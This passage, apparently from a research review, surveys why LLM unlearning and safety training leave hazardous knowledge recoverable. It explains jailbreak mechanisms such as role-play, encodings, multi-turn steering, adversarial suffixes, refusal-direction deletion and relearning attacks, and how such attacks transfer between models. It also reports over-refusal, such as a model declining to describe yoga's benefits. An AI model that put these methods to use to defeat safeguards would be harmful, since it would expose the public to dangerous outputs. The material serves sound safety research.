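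The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, or about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have survived. Retraining still recovered most of the dates even when Deeb and Roger made unlearning with RMU so aggressive that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%.

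The results differed for made-up birthdays that the researchers taught the model shortly before unlearning them. The recovery rate was below 35%, close to chance, for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. A developer who tests a method on newly taught facts could therefore overestimate how well it removes knowledge from pretraining.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that training a model unlearned with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of its hazardous capabilities. Those examples can't teach a model virology, so they must have undone whatever was hiding that knowledge. The study the survey cites for this result concluded that existing unlearning methods withstood attack about as well as safety training did.

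Some methods may do better than RMU. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attack that removes one direction from a model's internal activity. The attack substantially raised the biology scores of RMU models, and it recovered 64% of what unlearning had taken away with another method. It produced no confirmed recovery for two other methods, but this doesn't prove removal, because a different attack might succeed. Deeb and Roger say their own test also can't prove removal, because it could miss facts that a method had hidden separately in different parts of the model.

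Unlearning can also remove too much. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six methods and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to cause "catastrophic forgetting".

Some researchers have tried to make unlearning withstand retraining. One approach in the 2026 survey simulates the most damaging small change that an attacker could make to the weights, and trains the model so that this change doesn't restore the knowledge. Earlier defences of this kind have a poor record. Deeb and Roger attacked a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text, and after trying many training settings they recovered as much accuracy as they got from the unprotected model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a newer defence but warns that it isn't a complete guarantee,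 because the experiments covered only retraining attacks. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on models of 8 and 34 billion parameters, with slightly better general scores, but RMU's own history shows that a low score can't establish that the knowledge has gone.

### Training a new model to imitate the old one

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) showed that a model can behave as if it had never learned a subject and still retain knowledge of it. The researchers trained a model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. But when they trained both models on Korean afterward, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

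A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. All three had behaved alike before the retraining, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights.

The researchers turned this into a method. A developer first applies ordinary unlearning to a model, then trains a new one to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation. The new model learns what the old one still does, but doesn't inherit the weights in which the unwanted knowledge could remain. In some tests, it resisted relearning the unwanted material almost as well as a model that had never seen it. The result depends on how well the initial unlearning worked. When the team tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, the unlearning method RMU did relatively badly, and the model distilled from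 its output was less resistant than the others.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise and β sets the noise's strength. An α of 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and an α of 1 replaces them entirely with noise. This α is unrelated to the one in RMU. More damage makes the old knowledge harder to recover, but the repair then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

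That is still very expensive for a commercial model. If the proportions held at that scale, a developer that spent $100 million on pretraining would spend another $60–80 million on unlearning. But companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the large model first would add comparatively little to the cost. Lee and colleagues report that their method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, though their detailed comparisons tested the removal of languages and arithmetic from very small models.

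### Giving the knowledge its own weights

Removal would be easier if a model's dangerous knowledge were confined to a known set of weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, arrange this during pretraining with selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject changes only the reserved weights. On some of the text known to be harmless, the researchers switch the reserved weights off so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model. After pretraining, they set the reserved weights to zero.

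The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights handle most of a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mainly changes those weights too. The researchers tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

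In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. At any given level of general performance, the model knew less biology than one trained on filtered data. The method required extra computation, 5% according to one part of the paper and 6% according to another. They then retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. An RMU model needed 50 steps, the masked model 350, and models trained on filtered data 325 or 350, depending on how strict the filter was.

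The method matches filtering's resistance to retraining, and the researchers expect it to share filtering's weakness when a user supplies the missing information in a prompt. They call their results a proof of concept because the models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful scores. *Gradient Routing* (2024), the forerunner of the method, removed virology knowledge from a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters. Even after retraining on virology, the model's loss was 0.182 higher than normal on hazardous biology text and only 0.032 higher on general educational text.

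### When users cannot retrain the model

Retraining attacks require either the weights or a service that lets customers train the model. People who use a chatbot through a company's website have neither. Li, Pan and colleagues designed RMU for companies that offer models this way, and a company can apply it just before putting a model into service. If the company lets customers train the model, it can apply RMU again after they do. This should take little computation, since the method changes three layers and the team ran it for no more than a few hundred batches of text.

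For such a company, unlearning adds a second safeguard, since a user whose jailbreak gets past the refusal may receive nonsense instead of instructions. But the knowledge is still in the weights, and users can sometimes reach it without retraining the model. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which handwritten attacks jailbroke an RMU model that had resisted many automated ones. They accept that hiding knowledge well enough could in principle keep users safe. However, a company can test only the attacks it knows about, so it tends to overestimate its protection. Actually removing the knowledge would also protect against jailbreaks that haven't been invented yet.

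Unlearning also makes models less useful to legitimate users, and not only by removing ordinary virology knowledge. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forget set in a harmless question could make models treated with RMU and similar methods malfunction. Someone asking about the history of vaccination might get a garbled answer because of one technical term. The paper proposes adding random noise during training to reduce the problem.

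Li, Pan and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, would reserve the full model for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The company would then have to verify who these users are and what they intend. Selective gradient masking suits this arrangement because one training run produces both the full model and a version without the reserved weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also aims to control who can use a model's dual-use capabilities.

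The company would also have to guard the public version's weights almost as carefully as the original's. If it had used RMU, a thief could restore most of the missing knowledge by training the model on a few examples.

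## Why safety training leaves the knowledge within reach

Safety training only makes a model more likely to refuse, and leaves in place the dangerous knowledge that filtering and unlearning try to remove. Experiments since 2023 suggest that the change it makes is often narrow, so a user who gets past the refusal finds the knowledge largely intact.

### Two ways the training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, and researchers still use both.

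Wei and colleagues call one way that safety training fails "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. Suppose the company behind one of the film chatbots described earlier also trains it to write complete summaries on request. If a user then asks for one, the chatbot cannot both comply and keep the ending secret, and nothing guarantees that it will keep the secret. Wei and colleagues point out that the conflict exists even during safety training. The training objective for InstructGPT rewarded the answers people preferred, but it also penalised the model for moving far from the base model and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

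The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can have abilities that its refusals don't cover. If the film chatbot's refusal training was all in English, it might reveal an ending to someone who asked in Welsh. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines this scheme by looking at which domains of language a model's training covered.

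Wei and colleagues tested their explanations on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since superseded. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, and marked each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They did not check whether the answers were accurate.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested the role of competing objectives by comparing attacks with near-copies that lacked the conflict. One attack gave the model a harmless-looking instruction that was hard to follow while refusing. GPT-4 answered 7 of the 32 requests under this attack and 2 under its near-copy. It answered 8 under another attack and none under that attack's near-copy. Claude v1.3 answered none under the first attack, so the weakness was not equally serious in every model.

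The evidence for mismatched generalisation came from requests written in an unusual encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, but 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not understand the encoding. In this test, the more capable models were more vulnerable. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not solve the problem, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

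Combining attacks worked best. One combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. It also succeeded on 93% and 87%, respectively, of 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, so it is a universal jailbreak of both models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explores the same idea, that a model may resist each attack separately but fail when they are combined, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

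### Training that stops after the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training acts mostly on the start of a reply. If x is a request and h₁, h₂, h₃, … are the tokens of a harmful answer, the probability of the whole answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Safety training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero just by making the model less likely to begin one. Once a harmful answer has begun, the model may be as likely to continue it as the base model was.

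The opening of a model's reply strongly affects whether the rest is harmful. The base version of Meta's Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When researchers started each of its replies with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. The text base models are trained on contains many refusals, and a refusal is usually followed by more refusal. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin that way. The chat version of Llama-2 7B used one of two stock openings in 96.1% of its replies to these instructions.

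They then compared the base and chat versions at each position in a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) ÷ q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to a possible next token v, q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is 0 when the models agree. Suppose there were only two possible tokens, one starting a refusal and the other an answer. If the base model gave the refusal a probability of 5% and the chat model gave it 99%, D would be 2.9. If they gave some later token 60% and 62%, D would be less than 0.001. In both Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, Qi and colleagues found large differences over the first few tokens and much smaller ones after that.

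The shallowness results from how developers train models. People who write example replies don't begin explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through a sentence. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful reply, so the training has nothing to penalise later in the reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same result mathematically for two common training methods. Under its assumptions, the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens no matter how many steps the training takes.

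Qi and colleagues tried to extend safety training deeper into the response. They trained Llama-2 7B on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its general behaviour. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
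| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's answers to ordinary requests became only slightly worse. The judge preferred them to an older OpenAI model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But the automated search still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the instructions, so shallowness only partly explains jailbreaks. The deeper training also failed to withstand retraining on harmful examples, although it sometimes reduced the damage.

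Later methods have extended the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages, which suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. Yet *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the alignment of current language models as shallow. Its remedy has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before replying, so that safety no longer depends on the reply's opening words.

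### Refusal as a direction

With one dimension for each of its numbers, a token's activation is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in this space largely controls whether a model refuses. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each one, they compared its average activity on harmful and harmless instructions:

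r = (average on harmful instructions) − (average on harmless instructions)

If instructions were points on a flat map, and the harmful ones lay on average four kilometres east of the harmless ones, r would point east. A point's north–south position could hold other information, such as whether the instruction is about chemistry or cookery. Deleting the east–west part of every position would remove the difference that r measures and keep that other information.

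The models stopped refusing most harmful instructions when the researchers deleted the part of each model's activity that lay along r. Adding r instead made the models refuse harmless instructions, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Deleting the direction did little damage to general knowledge. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU fell from 79.9% to 79.8%, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 61.8% to 59.5%. The deletion adds no information, so any accurate content in the model's answers must already have been in the model. However, the team used automatic classifiers to detect harmful answers and did not have experts check them for accuracy.

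With the developers' standing instructions in place, a version of Qwen 7B altered in this way gave harmful answers to 79.2% of a standard set of 159 harmful requests, while a similarly altered Llama-2 7B did so for 22.6%. Without those instructions, which anyone who downloads a model can leave out, the figure for Llama-2 rose to 79.9%. Arditi and colleagues estimate that altering a model of 70 billion parameters costs less than $5 in computing. Users of a chatbot on a company's website cannot alter the model or remove its instructions.

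But a prompt may produce a similar effect. The researchers examined one jailbreak, found by automated search, on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. It greatly reduced activity along r and drew the model's attention away from the harmful part of the request. They acknowledge that one attack on one small model is thin evidence about jailbreaks in general, and caution that r might represent something like "danger" instead of refusal and that proprietary models may work differently.

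Later studies suggest that refusal is more complicated. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, some harmful and others incomplete or impossible to fulfil. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees). But pushing a model along any of them had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

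Joad and colleagues also found that deleting the direction for harmful requests nearly eliminated safety refusals, but models still declined 30–50% of prompts in the other categories. Arditi's direction therefore seems to control safety refusals effectively, but it does not seem to be the whole mechanism of refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open-weight models and distinguished two signals that r may combine, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. A model's activity mainly reflected whether the instruction was harmful at the end of the user's instruction, and whether the model would refuse at the end of the formatting markers that follow it. When a model answered a harmful instruction, its activity at the earlier point still resembled its activity for harmful instructions it refused. Some jailbreaks weakened the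 refusal signal without erasing the harmfulness signal.

This distinction is useful in practice because a developer can build a detector that reads the harm signal directly. Zhao and colleagues' detector performed about as well as Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the harm signal grows stronger as a harmful reply gets longer, although it is clearly readable only when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A signal in the model's activity could therefore be used to stop a harmful answer partway through, but ordinary safety training often fails to use it.

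### Attacks by the weakness they exploit

Most attacks exploit one or more of these weaknesses. Wei and colleagues measured their success rates on models from 2023, and the newer rates given here come from small open-weight models, so both sets are a poor guide to how often the leading chatbots of 2026 fail.

Fictional and role-playing attacks exploit competing objectives, since developers train models to stay in character when a user asks. Wei and colleagues found that the most effective popular attack of this kind they tested worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. The Claude result shows that developers can suppress known versions. Anthropic had apparently trained the model against harmful role play, but it then refused even a harmless request framed this way.

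Attacks that use an unusual style, language or encoding exploit mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow, because a stronger model can understand more disguises, and safety training has to cover each one or generalise to it. A developer can train against any disguise it knows about, so whether an old encoding still works is little evidence of whether a new one will.

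In gradual steering, the attacker approaches the forbidden subject over several turns. Each reply depends on the whole conversation, so the model is more likely to refuse if it refused earlier and more likely to cooperate after a series of cooperative answers. ShallowDefend was built to defend against multi-turn attacks, which suggests that researchers still considered them a problem in 2026.

Very long prompts give an attacker more opportunity to counteract safety training. Models adapt to patterns in their prompts, which is how they pick up a new task from a few examples, and a long prompt can establish a pattern that a refusal would break. Current models accept far longer prompts than 2023 models did, which makes more of these attacks possible but doesn't show that current models are worse at resisting them.

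Repeated sampling can get past a refusal because a chatbot normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If it answers with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% over a hundred attempts. Any model that samples its replies has this weakness to some extent, but the risk is small if p is tiny and the company limits repeated attempts.

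Automated search uses software to test many variations of a prompt and keep those that bring the model closer to complying. It works well against shallow training because the software only has to change the opening of the reply. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), three attacks of this kind succeeded between 0% and 30% of the time against reasoning models with 7 billion parameters. The model trained with the paper's own method had the lowest average success rate, 2.3%. Other attacks, including ones designed to defeat that method, might succeed more often.

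### Whether reasoning models resist better

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In deliberative alignment, developers train such a model to consider a safety policy during those steps. This could help with both of Wei and colleagues' failure modes, since the model can work out what a disguised request means and weigh helpfulness against the policy. It should also make a refusal depend less on the reply's first words. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its reasoning-based training greatly changed the model's output on safety prompts, throughout the reasoning and the answer, but had little effect on general prompts.

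*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared deliberative alignment with ordinary instruction training in two small models, using an attack in which another language model revises its prompt over up to eight rounds. The attack's success rate fell from 68% to 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B. The larger model benefited much more, but neither rate fell close to zero.

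The written reasoning may not be what improves safety. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple detector to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using its internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. Given one prompt that the model refused and one that it answered, the detector correctly identified which was which 84–95% of the time. After the model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. About three-quarters of the passages that seemed to reconsider the decision came when the outcome was already almost certain.

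Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome the same for 70–97% of prompts. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it never reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals. It made three of the models more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both.

Ri and colleagues used difficult harmful requests, not jailbreaks designed to defeat a particular model, so their results don't contradict the lower success rates in the deliberative alignment study. Training on safety reasoning may work mainly by changing the early decision. Ri and colleagues tested several such methods and found that the models refused more often, including when they shouldn't have, without showing more real deliberation. A company that relies on this training therefore needs to check how many legitimate users it turns away.

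### Whether a developer can rule out a behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that safety training cannot make a model immune to jailbreaks unless it removes the unwanted behaviour completely. They treat the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt s then changes the odds between the two:

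new odds of P₋ = [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) ÷ P₊(s)]

If the prompt is text that the bad component would be much more likely to write, the odds shift towards that component. Wolf and colleagues measure how distinguishable the two are with a number β. Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies its odds by about e^β, where e is 2.718. They prove that some prompt will bring the model's behaviour within a chosen margin ε of the bad component's, and that its length in sentences need be no more than about

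(1 ÷ β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a length of 2.4 sentences. If safety training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the length would rise only to 3.1 sentences, because it depends on the logarithm of α. These values of α and β are within the ranges the researchers estimated for Meta's Llama models.

The theorem extends to some common defences. If the developer puts standing instructions at the start of every conversation, the attacker's prompt must grow roughly in proportion to their length. If the system generates n replies and picks the best-behaved one, the prompt needs only log(n) ÷ β more sentences, or 0.7 for a thousand replies when β is 10. In a conversation, the attacker must also outweigh the model's own well-behaved replies.

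The proof depends heavily on the assumption that a language model contains a component that behaves badly whatever the prompt, and whose sentences keep distinguishing it from the rest of the model. This is a stronger condition than the model giving every piece of text a probability above zero, which practically all language models do. Wolf and colleagues describe their assumption as one way of modelling a language model that they could analyse, and leave it to others to find out how well it fits real ones. An attacker also can't extract the bad component to see what it would write. In their experiments, the researchers substituted a copy of the model that they had trained to misbehave.

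They tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and their guarantee covers only the next sentence. A request for a laboratory method requires a long, accurate answer, which a badly behaved component can supply only if the model has the knowledge. The theorem is therefore compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' results on filtering, since a prompt could stop a filtered model from refusing without giving it the missing knowledge.

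Safety training could still be useful even if the theorem holds for current chatbots. Makers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an attack with tools, because a safe only has to hold until somebody comes. Similarly, a chatbot's safeguards could be good enough if a jailbreak took more time, skill or money than most attackers would spend, or if the company usually noticed the attempt. Wolf and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model.

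That protection might be weak because, under their formula, making bad behaviour much rarer barely lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it. They also found that β was about five times higher in a safety-trained model than in its base model. A larger β shortens the prompt, so the training that makes bad behaviour rarer may also make it easier to elicit, though they leave this as a conjecture.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak also protects a model less when the jailbreak is universal than when it works for only one question. If someone spends 200 hours finding a method and a thousand people copy it, the search averages 12 minutes per person, and even less for each question they ask. By the time Fire and colleagues tried the Reddit method, the main work in using it was finding the post. To keep attacks difficult, a developer has to detect shared methods and block them quickly, perhaps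 with filters outside the model.

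## Why one attack can work on many questions and many models

A model's refusals on many subjects seem to depend on largely the same internal mechanism, so a jailbreak that interferes with that mechanism can work across those subjects. Whether it also works on another company's model depends on how similar the two models are, how firmly the second one refuses, and what other safeguards its developer has added.

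### One decision behind many refusals

A user can disguise a forbidden topic or disrupt the decision to refuse. In the film example, asking about a novel disguised the topic but worked for only a few films, while the word "marmalade" disabled the rule itself.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested whether real jailbreaks behave like "marmalade". They studied suffixes, which are short strings of mostly meaningless text that software finds by trial and error and adds to the end of a request. On each of four small open-weight models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions, then tried every suffix on the other 99 questions. If suffixes worked by disguising a topic, a suffix made for a question about fraud should work best on other questions about fraud.

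Similarity of topic turned out to matter little. A much better predictor was how far a suffix pushed the model's activity away from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified:

push = a·r − a′·r

Here a is the model's activity for the question alone, a′ is its activity once the suffix is added, and r is the refusal direction. The push is how far the suffix moves the activity in the direction opposite to r. When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were 3.6 to 35 times higher, depending on the model. When topic similarity was one standard deviation higher, the odds were only 1.04 to 1.9 times higher. Some suffixes failed on the question they were made for but worked on others.

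These are correlations, with modest experimental support. In a test on one model, Llama 3.2, the researchers made their software favour a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell at two others.

Those low rates also show that a typical suffix is far from universal, even on a small model with no outside filter. Suffixes vary widely in how universal they are, and *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that the more universal ones dominate the model's attention more. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. A search designed to find universal suffixes can find ones that work on many more requests. Zou and colleagues used software to search for one suffix that worked on 25 requests at once, then tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna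 7B, an open-weight chatbot, and on 84% with Llama-2 7B.

### Why guarded systems mostly yield narrow jailbreaks

Narrow jailbreaks are bound to be easier to find than universal ones, because a universal jailbreak also has to work on most other questions. Filters outside the chatbot make this difference in difficulty larger. Suppose company A adds a safety classifier that blocks any reply containing a film's ending. "Marmalade" still stops the chatbot refusing, but the classifier blocks nearly all 97 answers. Perhaps three get through because the classifier doesn't recognise the endings of those obscure films. The tester's universal jailbreak is now a narrow one, although the chatbot's own weakness hasn't changed.

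Anthropic uses this arrangement for cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, released in 2026 with classifiers alongside its safety training. In June 2026 the US government directed the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Willison noted that Anthropic described the jailbreak that prompted the order as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and maintained that nobody had found a universal one for Mythos. Even if Anthropic's assessment is right, a narrow jailbreak can be serious when the one answer it yields is dangerous enough.

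Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks scores breadth separately from how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but the company can still raise the technique's overall rating if the output is severe. Anthropic says breadth also matters because many harmful projects have several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them.

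### The first evidence across companies

Zou and colleagues also showed in 2023 that an attack developed on open-weight models could work on commercial chatbots whose weights the attackers had never seen. Their software searched for suffixes that made a model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. They ran the search on two open-weight model families, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried the resulting suffixes on 388 new requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that each commercial model answered.

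| Model | No attack | Best single short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for the OpenAI models. More importantly, the last column counts a success if any of four suffixes worked, and for PaLM-2 the team also checked eight replies to each prompt. No short suffix worked on most requests with any of these models. A longer suffix that combined three short ones worked on 79.6% of requests with GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% with GPT-4, so a single suffix was universal on only one of the five commercial models.

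*MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar divide for jailbreaks written by people. The researchers tried 85 existing prompts ten times on each of 20 forbidden questions, for a total of 17,000 attempts per chatbot. The prompts succeeded in 21.1% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 7.1% on GPT-4, but only 0.4% on Google's Bard and 0.6% on Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers counted any real attempt to answer as a success and did not check whether the answer was correct.

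Part of the gap may exist because people had written many of the prompts for ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues replaced the chatbot's name where necessary, but that doesn't adapt the rest of a prompt. Microsoft had said in March 2023 that Bing Chat ran on a version of GPT-4, so a difference in the underlying model is unlikely to explain why Bing Chat answered so much less often than OpenAI's GPT-4 chatbot. The researchers inferred from response times that Bard and Bing Chat checked replies as the model wrote them and stopped when they detected a violation. When the team designed new prompts with those checks in mind, its success rates rose to 14.5% on Bard and 13.6% on Bing Chat, so the services' resistance to existing jailbreaks had been a poor predictor of their resistance to new ones.

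### Four candidate causes of transfer

Companies train their models on overlapping text from the internet, and Zou and colleagues suggested that models trained on similar sources may share some weaknesses. But this overlap alone doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. *Snare* (2026) compared models with versions of themselves that had a small defensive adaptation. Each pair had identical pretraining, yet suffixes made for one version almost never worked on the other. The adaptation was meant to thwart this kind of attack, so the result doesn't rule out a role for shared text in transfer between ordinary models.

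*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) proposes using small models to screen prompts before they reach a large one. It gives an example of a jailbreak for a 70-billion-parameter model that also drew an unsafe reply from OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. But OPT-125m is a base model that never had safety training, so it had no trained refusal for the jailbreak to defeat.

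A second possible explanation is that the models had similar safety training. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attack that software had learned against one model succeeded 57.8% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Llama 4 refused more often under attack than without it. The researchers suggest that the developers of DeepSeek and the original model may have used similar safety data. Nobody outside the companies can compare the data, so this explanation remains a guess.

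There is better evidence that jailbreaks transfer more when developers train one model on another's outputs. Zou and colleagues thought their attacks might have succeeded against GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT. They proposed testing this by training similar imitators of other models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports a similar experiment on three pairs of open-weight models. The researchers trained one model in each pair on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator worked better on the model it imitated in all three pairs, even though the training data included none of that model's responses to harmful requests.

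Angell and colleagues attribute this to the fourth candidate, similar internal representations. They measured similarity by giving two models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and listing, for each prompt, the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. The score is

similarity = links that both models share ÷ links found in either model

where a link connects a prompt to one of its 100 nearest neighbours. If two models agreed on 50 of every prompt's neighbours, the score would be 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. In one pair, imitation raised it from 0.28 to 0.42, which corresponds to agreement on about 59 neighbours instead of 44.

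The team also compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families without any imitation training, using 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests. The more strongly a jailbreak worked on one model, the more likely it was to succeed on another, and this relationship was more reliable between similar models. No pair with very similar representations showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer.

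Training on another model's answers may change much more than the similarity score, including the style of a model's replies. The rise in transfer also didn't closely follow the rise in similarity. The last two explanations are hard to separate, because imitation makes representations more alike. The study included no commercial chatbots, which outsiders can't examine in this way.

Similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. An attack strong enough to overcome a firm refusal is more than strong enough to overcome a weaker one. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) likewise found that attacks developed on stronger open-weight models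 often worked on smaller ones, while the largest model resisted most attacks developed on other models.

### Whether transfer has weakened

Automatically generated suffixes now seem to transfer poorly to the leading companies' models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) ran a test like Zou and colleagues' with a better search, and its suffix succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Success rates stayed low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, all of which are now old. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on a Qwen model transferred best to other open-weight models, reaching a 56.5% success rate on a larger Qwen. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were the most resistant, and Gemini fell between them and the open-weight models.

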